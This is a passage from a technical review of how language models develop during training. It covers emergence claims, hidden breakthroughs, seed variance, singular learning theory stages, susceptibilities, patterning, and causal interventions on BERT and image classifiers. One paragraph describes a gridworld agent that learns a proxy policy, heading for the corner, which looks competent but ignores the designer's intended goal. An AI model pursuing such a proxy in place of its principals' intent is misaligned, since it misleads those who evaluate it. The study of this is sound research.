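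Schaeffer and colleagues then examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Over 92% of the claimed cases used either exact match or a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answer. They also produced a jump on purpose by training image-compressing networks whose average error fell smoothly with size, then counting only the images whose error was below a cutoff.

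"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reaches a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. It states that language models may have emergent abilities and that only some of the reported ones result from the metric used to measure them.

### Jumps that remain under a continuous measure

Critics have questioned how much of the evidence this objection explains. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks on which performance still jumps after a change of metric, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet. It also criticises a measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps on BIG-Bench, which divides a model family's total improvement by the typical improvement from one size to the next. A family of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% gets only 8.5 on this measure, too low to count as emergence,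 despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether such transitions are only a measurement effect, using checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, accuracy at all three sizes stayed at chance, about 25%, until the pretraining loss fell to roughly 2.2, and then rose. The probability of the correct answer, a continuous measure, began to rise at the same loss. Both measures then climbed gradually, so the results are evidence that the improvement had a real starting point, but not that it was sudden.

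Baherwani and colleagues found sharper changes. In one test, a Pythia model had to repeat a pattern from earlier in its prompt. The probability it assigned to the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. The checkpoints were about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, apart, so the change may have been gradual within that gap.

Probability can also make a steady change look sudden, because the network calculates it from internal scores through a curve that is steepest near 50%. If the log-odds of the correct token rise evenly from −6 to 6, its probability goes from 12% to 88% in the middle third of the period and changes much less before and after. A jump in probability is therefore more convincing evidence of a real transition if the log-odds jump too.

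Baherwani and colleagues got stronger evidence from an intervention. They ran the earlier checkpoint with the attention patterns of 16 heads copied from the later one. This recovered most of the missing ability on repetition and on other tasks, so the change in behaviour depended on a specific change inside the model. However, they chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt, so the result might be weaker on other prompts.

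*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported transitions but not all, since sharp changes also occur in continuous metrics and in models' internal activity. According to the review, it is still an open question which changes in behaviour reflect changes in mechanism.

### Sudden changes in a smooth loss curve

A smooth loss curve can also hide sudden changes. Suppose a model learns 100 skills, each suddenly but at a different time, and each accounts for 1% of the total fall in loss. The overall curve will look almost perfectly smooth. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) that this happens in practice, and that most sudden changes go unnoticed because researchers average over all the data.

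One remedy is to follow the loss on each example separately. But predicting one token may require several skills that the model learns at different times, so Kangaslahti and colleagues also divide each example's loss by direction of movement in the space of weights. First they choose a set of directions, mainly those in which the loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints. For each example x and direction b, they then estimate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement in that direction:

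(slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance the weights moved along b) + a correction for curvature

Adding up these amounts over training gives one curve for each example in each direction. A clustering program groups examples whose curves have similar shapes, and the researchers look for a skill that the examples in each group share.

They tried this on a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. For example, in 358 + 264 the last digits make 12, so the model has to write 2 and carry 1. Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions but did not reveal carrying. Only 51% of the examples in the best cluster involved a carry, compared with 97% when they divided the loss by direction. About 36% of the clusters from the divided loss also had a sudden change after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off. Clustering the ordinary curves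 found no such changes.

The 97% partly reflects the number of attempts, because the method makes separate clusters for each of many directions and the figure is for the best cluster. But one of the top two directions alone produced a cluster with 90% carries, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

In a 40-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia, the method found groups of examples that shared a grammatical pattern. One group involved predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another consisted of noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and the loss on these moved in the opposite direction to the loss on similar phrases in lists. These results are harder to check than the arithmetic results because nobody knows in advance what skills the model should learn, and the researchers chose the final labels by hand.

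The method also needs far more checkpoints than most public models have. For the addition model, Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the loss every 20 steps. Following the loss on separate groups of examples takes less compute and is possible with any model, but it would not have detected carrying in the addition model.

### Differences between runs

Averages over training runs cause a similar problem. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), again including Saphra, trained many small models that differed only in their seed. In one experiment, the models turned statements like "My unicorn does move" into questions ("Does my unicorn move?"). The training examples fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one that moves the first suitable verb. New sentences then showed which rule a model had learned. Most six-layer models got all the new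 sentences right, while some got none.

If seven runs out of ten score 100% and three score zero, the average is 70%, even though no run scored close to that. A 70% average can also reflect the individual runs accurately, as it did for three-layer models in the same experiment, which each scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. Telling the two cases apart requires the score of each run.

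Zhao and colleagues use this to explain emergence with model size. In an addition task with 200 seeds per size, the share of successful runs rose gradually as models got larger, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures. Someone who trained one model of each size would probably see a sudden jump and could easily mistake the size where it occurred for the smallest capable of the task, even though some smaller models had succeeded. Successful runs first appeared at three layers, so there was a real minimum size, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

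The split between runs also appears with continuous scoring, so pass/fail scoring alone doesn't explain it. To imitate different seeds without much compute, Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of the half-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomly reset the last attention layer and output layer in each, and trained them further on news text with 10% MMLU questions. Some copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format, while the others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The copies also formed separate groups when scored by loss, a continuous measure. The distribution of their losses on the training data as a whole had a single peak, so the split was specific to the task. Resetting two layers is a limited substitute for training from scratch, and full runs might vary more or less.

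Baherwani and colleagues found comparable variation over training time in the PolyPythias. On the repetition task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten seeds succeeded at both 160M and 410M. The successful runs learned the task at very different steps, and larger models learned it earlier on average. A curve averaged over such runs rises gradually even if every model learned the task suddenly. Reporting how many runs acquired the behaviour, and the range of steps at which they did, is more informative. Three runs are too few for this, because if only half of all runs learn a behaviour, three runs will still all learn it one time in eight.

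### Judging a claimed date

A credible date for a behaviour is a range between two checkpoints, reported with the rule that produced it, such as a score threshold. Readers can then check how much the date changes under a different threshold. If a score rises from 10% to 90% between neighbouring checkpoints, any threshold between those values gives the same date. If thresholds of 30% and 70% give dates far apart, the behaviour developed gradually, and any single date depends mostly on the threshold chosen.

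The next check on a claim of sudden change is a continuous measure, preferably on a logarithmic scale. If only exact match jumps, answer length and the number of test questions may explain it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump also persists with a different prompt and a different subset of the data, and whether there is a mechanism behind it. Changing the prompt matters most for early checkpoints, which may fail because of the format. Separate results for different kinds of examples can reveal a change that the average hides.

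A claim about a training recipe or a type of model needs dates from several seeds, along with the number of runs in which the behaviour never appeared. The evidence is most convincing when researchers also find an internal change that happens at the same time and show by intervention that the behaviour depends on it, as Olsson and colleagues did for their small models.

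## Finding stages from the geometry of the loss

To find when a behaviour emerged in training, a researcher has to choose in advance which behaviour to test for. With Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, researchers can look for changes without making that choice first. They measure the shape of the loss around each checkpoint and divide training into stages at the points where this measurement levels off. They then look for a change in behaviour during each stage.

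### Degeneracy in the loss landscape

The loss landscape is the function that gives a network's loss for every setting of its weights. If a network had only two weights, the landscape would be like a map on which the weights are the coordinates and the loss is the height of the ground.

Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct output is the input itself. Any two weights whose product is 1 give the correct output, so 2 and 0.5 work as well as 1 and 1. The weight pairs with the lowest loss therefore lie along a curve, and small changes that follow the curve leave the loss unchanged. A loss landscape that allows such changes is called degenerate. Large networks are degenerate in many ways at once.

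The learning coefficient, λ, measures degeneracy. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant. Some landscapes need an extra logarithmic factor. The table follows examples from Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

| Loss near its lowest point | Shape | λ |
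|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | Bowl | 1 |
| w₁² | Valley, because w₂ has no effect | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | Bowl with a much flatter bottom | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | Two valleys that cross | 1/4 |

In the first case, the weights with a loss below ε fill a circle of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so λ is 1. In the second case, they fill a strip of width 2√ε. Halving ε leaves 71% of the area, so λ is 1/2. The tiny network with a product of 1 also has a λ of 1/2, since only movement across the valley changes the loss.

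A weight adds 1/2 to the coefficient if the loss depends on it quadratically, and nothing if it is unused. The coefficient is therefore something like a count of the weights in use, and researchers treat it as a measure of the solution's complexity. It does not measure steepness, because 100w₁² + w₂² is steeper than w₁² + w₂² but has the same coefficient.

### How more data can favour a more complex solution

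Watanabe's theory concerns Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all possible settings of the weights, rather than choosing one, and updates those probabilities as data arrive. After n samples, the probability of a setting is proportional to its initial probability times e^(−n × loss).

The total probability of a region depends on how low its loss is and on how much room there is near the bottom. Only weights within about 1/n of the region's lowest loss, L, keep much probability, and by the volume formula they take up a volume proportional to (1/n)^λ. Multiplying e^(−nL) by n^(−λ) and taking the negative logarithm gives the region's free energy:

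F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Because nL grows faster than log n, complexity matters most when data are scarce. For example, a simple solution might have a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and a complex one a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 60. The complex solution has the lower free energy once 0.01n exceeds 50 log n, at about n = 54,500.

| Samples | F of the simple solution | F of the complex solution |
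|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,453 |
| 53,500 | 26,859 | 26,868 |
| 54,500 | 27,359 | 27,359 |
| 55,500 | 27,859 | 27,850 |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 49,691 |

A small difference in free energy means a large difference in probability. The odds are about 12,000 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 53,500 samples, and about 6,600 to 1 in favour of the complex one at 55,500. This kind of learner can therefore change abruptly even when its data arrive at a steady rate and contain nothing new. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including the starting probabilities, which can delay or prevent the switch.

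### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Nobody can compute the volume V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proposed estimating the coefficient by sampling around one set of weights, which is why it is called local. The procedure for a checkpoint with weights w* is as follows.

1. Start at w* and measure the loss there.
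2. Take a batch of training text and make a small noisy step:

   wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2) [nβ ∇L(wₜ) + γ(wₜ − w*)] + √ε × random noise

Here ε is the step size. The first term in the brackets moves the weights downhill, and the second pulls them back towards the checkpoint.
3. Repeat this at least a few hundred times, recording the loss at each step. Run several such chains from the same checkpoint.
4. Subtract the loss at w* from the average recorded loss, and multiply the difference by nβ.

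The setting nβ determines how strongly the loss counteracts the noise that spreads the samples out. In a direction where the loss is a quadratic bowl, the noise raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), however steep the bowl is, because samples stay closer to the bottom of a steeper one. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, as the theory requires. In a direction that doesn't affect the loss, the samples spread freely and add nothing to the average loss.

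The result depends heavily on the settings. If the step size is too large, the estimate diverges, and if it is too small, the chains end before the estimate has settled. If the pull γ is too weak, the samples move away to weights with lower loss and the estimate can turn negative, which a true coefficient cannot be. Settings that work at the end of training can fail on earlier checkpoints, so Hoogland and colleagues tested theirs on both. For a language model with about 3 million weights, they used 20 chains of 200 steps, with ε at 0.001, γ at 100 and nβ at 21.7. Running the estimate on all the model's checkpoints took about 200 hours on one A100 processor.

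*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) tested the method on deep linear networks, simplified networks for which theory gives the exact value. The estimates matched the true values in networks of up to 100 million weights. There is no exact value to compare against for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The definition also assumes that the checkpoint lies at a low point of the landscape, which is unlikely halfway through training. The estimates are still stable if γ is large enough, and Hoogland and colleagues describe the reason as an open problem.

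### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues applied the method to two models. The first was the language model with 3 million weights, which had two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward layers. The second had about 50,000 weights and learned a regression task. Each prompt contained input-output pairs generated by a hidden linear rule with some noise, and the model had to predict the output for the next input.

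They smoothed each coefficient curve and placed a boundary wherever its slope, measured against the logarithm of the step number, was zero or nearly zero. The coefficient therefore rises or falls during a stage and is roughly flat at the boundaries. A transition such as the formation of induction heads happens within a stage, not at a boundary.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in λ | What changed in the model |
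|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts each token from the one before |
| Language 2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses token positions and learns common short sequences |
| Language 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| Language 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
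| Language 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |
| Regression 1 | 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts about zero, the best guess without context |
| Regression 2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns the rule from the examples in the prompt |
| Regression 3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression 4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Gets still worse on them, and more weights shrink to zero |
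| Regression 5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant found |

Several of the matches are close. Near the end of the first language stage, the model's loss for matching token-pair frequencies came within 0.3 of the lowest possible. Until then, deleting its information about token positions barely changed the loss. During the second stage it learned common sequences of three or four tokens, such as the three pieces of "Linux". The heads that later formed the induction mechanism also began passing information to one another in this stage, before their attention patterns or the model's in-context learning had visibly changed.

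The stages were fairly consistent across training runs. With five seeds, every language model went through the first four stages, although in three runs the fifth stage split in two. All five regression models went through all five stages. Two common measures of curvature detected only one of the four boundaries between stages in the regression model, so the method finds boundaries that these simpler measures miss, although the first two boundaries are also visible in the loss curve.

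The match with induction heads is the most convincing, because other researchers had already described that change and how to measure it. For the other stages, the team looked for changes after drawing the boundaries, and such a search has many chances to succeed. It found nothing for the last stage of either model, which suggests that it was not too lenient. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a later study of the same language model, still lists the main changes of the fifth stage as undetermined.

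The study's claims became more cautious. Its first version, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), stated that in-context learning emerges in discrete stages. The final version calls the results suggestive evidence of a link between degeneracy and development, and leaves the question of whether one causes the other to future work.

### Coefficients for single attention heads

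A single coefficient for a whole network can hide changes in its parts, much as an average loss can hide the learning of separate skills. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the coefficient for each of the language model's 16 heads, letting the sampling change only that head's weights.

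The curves of the heads were similar at first and then diverged. Clustering them by shape produced groups that matched the functions the researchers had identified by other means, such as attending to the previous token or continuing a repeated pattern. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with low coefficients, while heads that had memorised many common token sequences ended with high ones. This is good evidence that the coefficient captures something like complexity, since a long list of phrases takes more information to describe than a rule.

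The team also replaced the training text with computer code while sampling. Two induction heads with almost equal coefficients on general text had different coefficients on code, and the higher one suggested that its head had specialised in patterns common there. To check, the researchers disabled each head and looked at where predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient, these places involved more punctuation and special characters. Wang and colleagues cannot guarantee that the estimated coefficients are accurate for transformers, but they are more confident in the order, so a head with a higher estimate is probably more complex.

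### Susceptibilities and patterning

Replacing general text with code shows how a head responds to one broad kind of data. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced a finer measure, susceptibility, which is how much a component's average excess loss during sampling would change if the training data contained slightly more of a particular token in a particular context.

Measuring this by retraining would take one training run per token. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, explain why it is unnecessary. By a theorem from statistical physics, the response of an average to a small disturbance equals a covariance in the undisturbed system. Researchers can therefore sample weights around the existing checkpoint and compute, up to a scale factor,

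χ = −Cov(excess loss due to the component, loss on the token − average loss)

If disturbing an induction head harms the prediction of a repeated name more than predictions in general, that name has a negative susceptibility for the head. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million weights. They found 510 groups with a recognisable theme, such as a grammatical pattern or mathematical notation. Half of these groups matched features from sparse autoencoders, a more established tool for splitting a network's activity into interpretable units.

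Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use the same numbers in reverse, to choose training data that will produce a desired structure. If h stands for the emphasis on each kind of data and μ for the measurements of internal structure, then for small changes

Δμ ≈ χ Δh

Solving this for Δh gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired change in μ. The researchers first tested the idea on the 3-million-weight language model. The susceptibilities identified tokens that continue a repeated pattern, and the researchers retrained the model with these tokens counting zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, with four runs at each setting. At zero, induction heads hardly formed. At two and four they formed sooner, and at four the models often ended up with three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. Anyone who knows what induction heads do might have predicted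 this, so the experiment mainly shows that the method can find the relevant text on its own.

In the second experiment, a harder test, a small transformer had to judge whether a row of brackets was correctly formed. It could check that the brackets nest properly or just count whether there are as many opening as closing ones. The training data contained no rows on which the two rules disagree, such as "))((", so both rules scored perfectly. According to the theory, Bayesian learning then favours whichever solution has the lower coefficient. Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise only one solution's coefficient, added more of them, and trained 100 models on each version of the data. They then tested the models on rows where the rules disagree.

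| Examples added | Intended effect | Measured effect on λ | Mean share of test rows judged by nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 0.310 |
| Nested rows with two extra closing brackets | Raise λ for the nesting rule | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| Rows with nearly equal numbers of each bracket | Raise λ for the counting rule | Fell for both, much more for nesting | 0.497 |

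The two rules agree on every added example, so the researchers changed how the models generalised without showing them the right answer in cases where the rules disagree. The first set of examples worked as predicted and eliminated the nesting rule from all 100 models. The second set moved the models in the intended direction, but by lowering a coefficient it was not supposed to affect. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for the formula, which holds only for very small changes. This is a serious limitation for developers, because useful changes to a training corpus are rarely that small.

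*Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the method to much larger networks. It uses susceptibilities to reduce biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning.

### Stages in reinforcement learning

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to agents that learn from rewards. They replaced the loss with regret, which is the difference between the best possible average reward and the agent's own. Their proof covers settings where no sequence of actions can earn more than the best policy would expect, as is the case when the environment contains no randomness. A switch between two policies then occurs at the number of episodes n* for which

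n* / log n* = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret)

This is the same condition as in the earlier example, where the right-hand side was 50/0.01, or 5,000.

To test the prediction on ordinary training, they had a network steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid of 11 by 11 squares. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and otherwise anywhere. The agents typically learned three policies in turn. At first they moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Then they headed for the corner and took the cheese if they could pass it on the way. Finally they went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs the average coefficient was about 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, and it rose steeply whenever regret dropped. (Elliott and colleagues call the plateaus phases, so their boundaries are the rapid changes and not the pauses.)

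The phases depended on the training conditions, and with some settings the agents skipped the second policy. The second phase matters for safety because an agent whose training ended there would seem competent whenever the cheese was in the corner, but would otherwise ignore the goal its designer probably had in mind. Elliott and colleagues argue that training can favour a simpler policy of this kind over a better but more complex one until the agent has seen enough episodes.

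### Objections and replies

Unlike Bayesian learning, gradient descent follows a single path through the landscape and may never reach the region with the lowest free energy. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but not directly applicable to gradient descent. Supporters of the theory accept this. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between the two kinds of learning a hypothesis, and Elliott and colleagues call its exact form an open challenge. Supporters therefore derive predictions from the Bayesian theory and test them on networks trained in the usual way.

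Some of those predictions have held up in the gridworld and in the bracket experiment, which makes the theory a useful guide in small settings. This does not establish that free energy drives ordinary training, since another theory might predict the same results. The stages in which the coefficient fell are harder for the theory to explain. A fall in λ at constant loss does lower the free energy, but the standard account describes moves to more complex solutions, and Hoogland and colleagues say that a full explanation is missing. This objection affects their method of finding stages less than it affects the theory, because the coefficient describes the landscape around a checkpoint however the network arrived there, and a boundary can be useful even if the Bayesian account of it is wrong.

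A stage in the geometry also doesn't have to be a stage in behaviour. In the gridworld, the coefficient drifted downwards late in the third phase while the policy stayed practically the same, so the network was finding a simpler way to do what it already did. Behaviour can also change without the coefficient showing it. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to show up in the coefficient of a whole model, so a new tendency to refuse one kind of request could easily leave no trace. They say the method can detect changes without prior knowledge of the mechanism, but grant that someone still has to interpret what it detects. Estimates for single heads or particular kinds of text make smaller changes visible, but then the researcher again has to choose where to look.

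Another worry is that the programme concentrates too much on transitions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as an attempt to understand training as a series of phase transitions, using different tools from other theories with the same goal. If most learning is gradual, such an approach misses most of it, as the programme's founders acknowledged in 2023. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists developmental interpretability separately from a broader approach that studies the causes of behaviour across time. The newer methods partly address this worry. Researchers can compute susceptibilities at any checkpoint, whether or not anything sudden is happening, and patterning changes the data from the start of training without reference to stages.

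### Three phases in the spectrum of representations

A different geometric method examines the network's internal activity instead of its weights. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, gave each checkpoint 15,000 passages of web text and recorded the list of numbers that the last layer computes at the final token. They then measured how the variation among these lists was spread over different directions. If pᵢ is the share of the variation in direction i, the effective number of directions is

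exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two directions with equal shares give a value of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. A second measure is how quickly the shares fall from largest to smallest.

Pythia and OLMo 2 models went through three phases during pretraining, while their loss fell almost steadily. Their internal activity collapsed onto a few directions during a short warm-up. It then spread out to two or three times as many, in what Li and colleagues call the entropy-seeking phase. It became concentrated again in the compression-seeking phase, although OLMo 2 7B later showed signs of further expansion and contraction.

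The phases coincided with changes in what the models could do. During the expansion, the Pythia models' predictions came to resemble the frequencies of short word sequences in the training corpus, most closely near the end of that phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose mostly during the compression that followed. The rise may look sudden partly because whole answers were marked right or wrong. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved throughout both phases.

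Li and colleagues also reproduced the three phases in a very simple network. The phases appeared only when some outputs were much more frequent than others and the internal representation had fewer dimensions than there were possible outputs. Both conditions hold for language models. The researchers report similar changes during post-training, where supervised fine-tuning and preference training expanded the representations, while reinforcement learning with checkable answers contracted them and made the models' outputs less varied.

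Both methods suggest that models learn short word sequences before they make good use of distant context. The phases don't obviously correspond, since one method finds five stages in a small attention-only model and the other finds three in much larger models. The warm-up phase coincides with the period when developers gradually raise the step size, so it may reflect the training schedule more than anything the model learns. The spectral method needs far less compute, because it only requires running each checkpoint on some text, whereas the sampling method takes thousands of additional training steps per checkpoint. But the spectral method has no equivalent of the free-energy formula to predict when one solution gives way to another.

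### The largest models studied

The largest model in the spectral study is Pythia 12B. Work based on singular learning theory has studied models nearly this large, but not to find stages. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which relates the learning coefficient to how far a network can be compressed, used Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights for most of its experiments. The susceptibilities in *Patterning in Practice* come from Google's Gemma 2 9B, which has about 9 billion weights. As of September 2026, *Math for AI safety* described the search for stages as limited to relatively small networks, with only preliminary validation.

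Another obstacle is that the sampling chains can carry the weights outside the neighbourhood that the theory describes. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applied the sampling method to every component of a model at 154 checkpoints and found that the chains went well outside it. The study therefore treats the results as responses to sizeable disturbances rather than as local coefficients. The same caution may apply to small models. With nβ at 21.7, the rise of 26.4 in the estimate during the first language stage means that the average excess loss of the samples grew by about 1.2, roughly half the fall in the model's own loss during that stage. Estimates from such samples can still show when a network becomes more sensitive to changes in its weights, but they may not be close to the λ in the free-energy formula.

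## Testing whether an earlier change caused a later behaviour

When an internal change appears shortly before a new behaviour, the timing is only weak evidence that the change caused the behaviour. Much of a network changes early in training, so many changes precede almost any later behaviour. If a researcher tracks 40 internal measurements and 20 shift before the behaviour appears, some of those shifts will be coincidental. An unmeasured third change may also have caused both the internal change and the behaviour.

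Experiments on a finished model may not show whether an earlier change caused a later behaviour. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines how language models learn to choose between two names when the text has repeated the wrong one. Their accuracy falls below chance during training, then recovers at about the time one attention head starts to lower the repeated name's score. In the mature 1B model, replacing this head's output with its average halved the model's preference for the right name, yet the model still chose correctly 99.3% of the time. This shows that the finished model uses the head, but not that the head caused the recovery. A more direct test is to put the mature head's activity or weights into a checkpoint from before the recovery and see whether accuracy improves, much as Baherwani and colleagues did with attention patterns.

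### Changing the training

Even a successful transplant does not show that the model needed the structure in order to learn the behaviour. For that, researchers have to change the training. One way is to add a term to the loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × amount of the structure

Gradient descent suppresses the structure when λ is positive and promotes it when λ is negative. If suppressing the structure prevents the behaviour, and delaying the structure delays the behaviour, coincidence is unlikely to explain the link. The method works only for structures that researchers can measure with a smooth formula, because gradient descent needs a slope to follow.

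Another way to test this is to restart training from a checkpoint in two branches that differ in a single respect, such as the penalty or the last stretch of pretraining text, which Lu and colleagues varied. The branches share their history up to the fork, so differences in earlier training cannot explain why they diverge. Forking at several points also shows when the change matters.

A weaker design needs no intervention. Researchers train many models with different seeds and check whether those that have the structure also show the behaviour. This can reveal a reliable association, but an unmeasured factor could still cause both the structure and the behaviour.

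### Syntactic attention in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) used a training penalty to study how BERT learns grammar. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in particular grammatical relations, a pattern the paper calls syntactic attention structure. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds".

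To measure it, they treated each head as a crude grammatical parser. Every word except the main one has a parent, the word it depends on, so the parent of "ugly" is "nests". If αᵢⱼ is the attention from word i to word j, a head's guess for the parent of word i is the word j with the largest value of

max(αᵢⱼ, αⱼᵢ)

For each type of relation, they used the head that predicted best, then calculated the share of words for which the prediction was correct.

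They trained BERT on books and English Wikipedia with three seeds. In every run, the loss fell steeply over a period of 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention rose abruptly at the start of this drop and soon levelled off. The models then improved on BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. To date each change, the researchers looked for the step t at which the curve f bent upwards most sharply, meaning the step with the largest value of

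[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Both changes remained abrupt under continuous measures, so pass/fail scoring does not explain them.

There was still reason to doubt that syntactic attention caused grammatical ability, because across the 25 fully trained MultiBERTs, models with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. But all of these models had acquired the attention structure, and their grammar scores were close to 83 or 84%. With so little variation, a correlation would have been hard to detect.

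Chen and colleagues therefore trained new models with a penalty or a reward on attention between grammatically related words, which they identified with an automatic parser. They fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, before testing it. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
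|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither it nor grammatical ability had a clear onset. General damage to the model does not fully explain the lower grammar score, because promoting the structure raised the loss even more and left the score unchanged. The structure seems to be necessary for normal performance, but the models learned a good deal of grammar without it. Chance on BLiMP is 50%, and the suppressed models scored 17 percentage points above chance at 100,000 steps, compared with the usual 24, and 12 points above at 300,000 steps, compared with the usual 25. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for grammatical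 ability is therefore too strong.

The researchers also varied when they removed the penalty. This changed when syntactic attention emerged, and grammar always improved after it did, which is better evidence of a causal link than the original sequence. Suppressing syntactic attention for 3,000 steps made it appear sooner and more strongly. Longer suppression delayed and weakened it, and when suppression lasted long enough, the sudden rise no longer occurred.

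The brief suppression also helped slightly. The loss was 1.75 instead of 1.77, which means the model typically gave the correct word about 2% more probability. Chen and colleagues attribute this to competition between strategies. Models trained with the penalty had their own early improvement at around step 6,000, apparently because they learned to use distant words instead of grammatical neighbours. Briefly suppressing syntactic attention may have given this other strategy a head start. Removing the penalty midway through that early improvement produced the worst models on every measure, worse even than removing it later.

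By 300,000 steps the benefit had disappeared, and both versions had a loss of 1.55. But the predictions of briefly suppressed and ordinary models differed more than those of ordinary models with different seeds. An early intervention can therefore have a lasting effect on a model's behaviour that doesn't show up in its average scores.

### Neurons tuned to a single class

Syntactic attention turned out to matter for the behaviour that researchers had associated with it. The class-selective neurons of image classifiers, which respond mainly to one kind of picture, did not. A common measure of selectivity is

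(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the neuron's average response to its favourite class and r its average response to all the others. A neuron that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

Researchers had tried to test whether selective neurons mattered by disabling them in trained networks, with conflicting results. As Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful*, disabling a neuron only shows what happens to a network that developed with that neuron in place. It may also have no effect if several neurons do the same job. Leavitt and Morcos instead added selectivity to the loss, so that they could turn it down or up during training.

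In ResNet18, trained with 20 seeds per setting, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Reducing it to 0.12 gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training, and reducing it below 0.10 made accuracy progressively worse. Two other networks did not improve. One kept its accuracy when selectivity was cut by a factor of 2.5, and the other lost about 1 percentage point when selectivity was cut by a factor of ten. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks.

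The penalty might have spread the same selectivity over combinations of neurons instead of reducing it. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that selectivity had fallen in these too, although hardly at all in the last two layers they examined.

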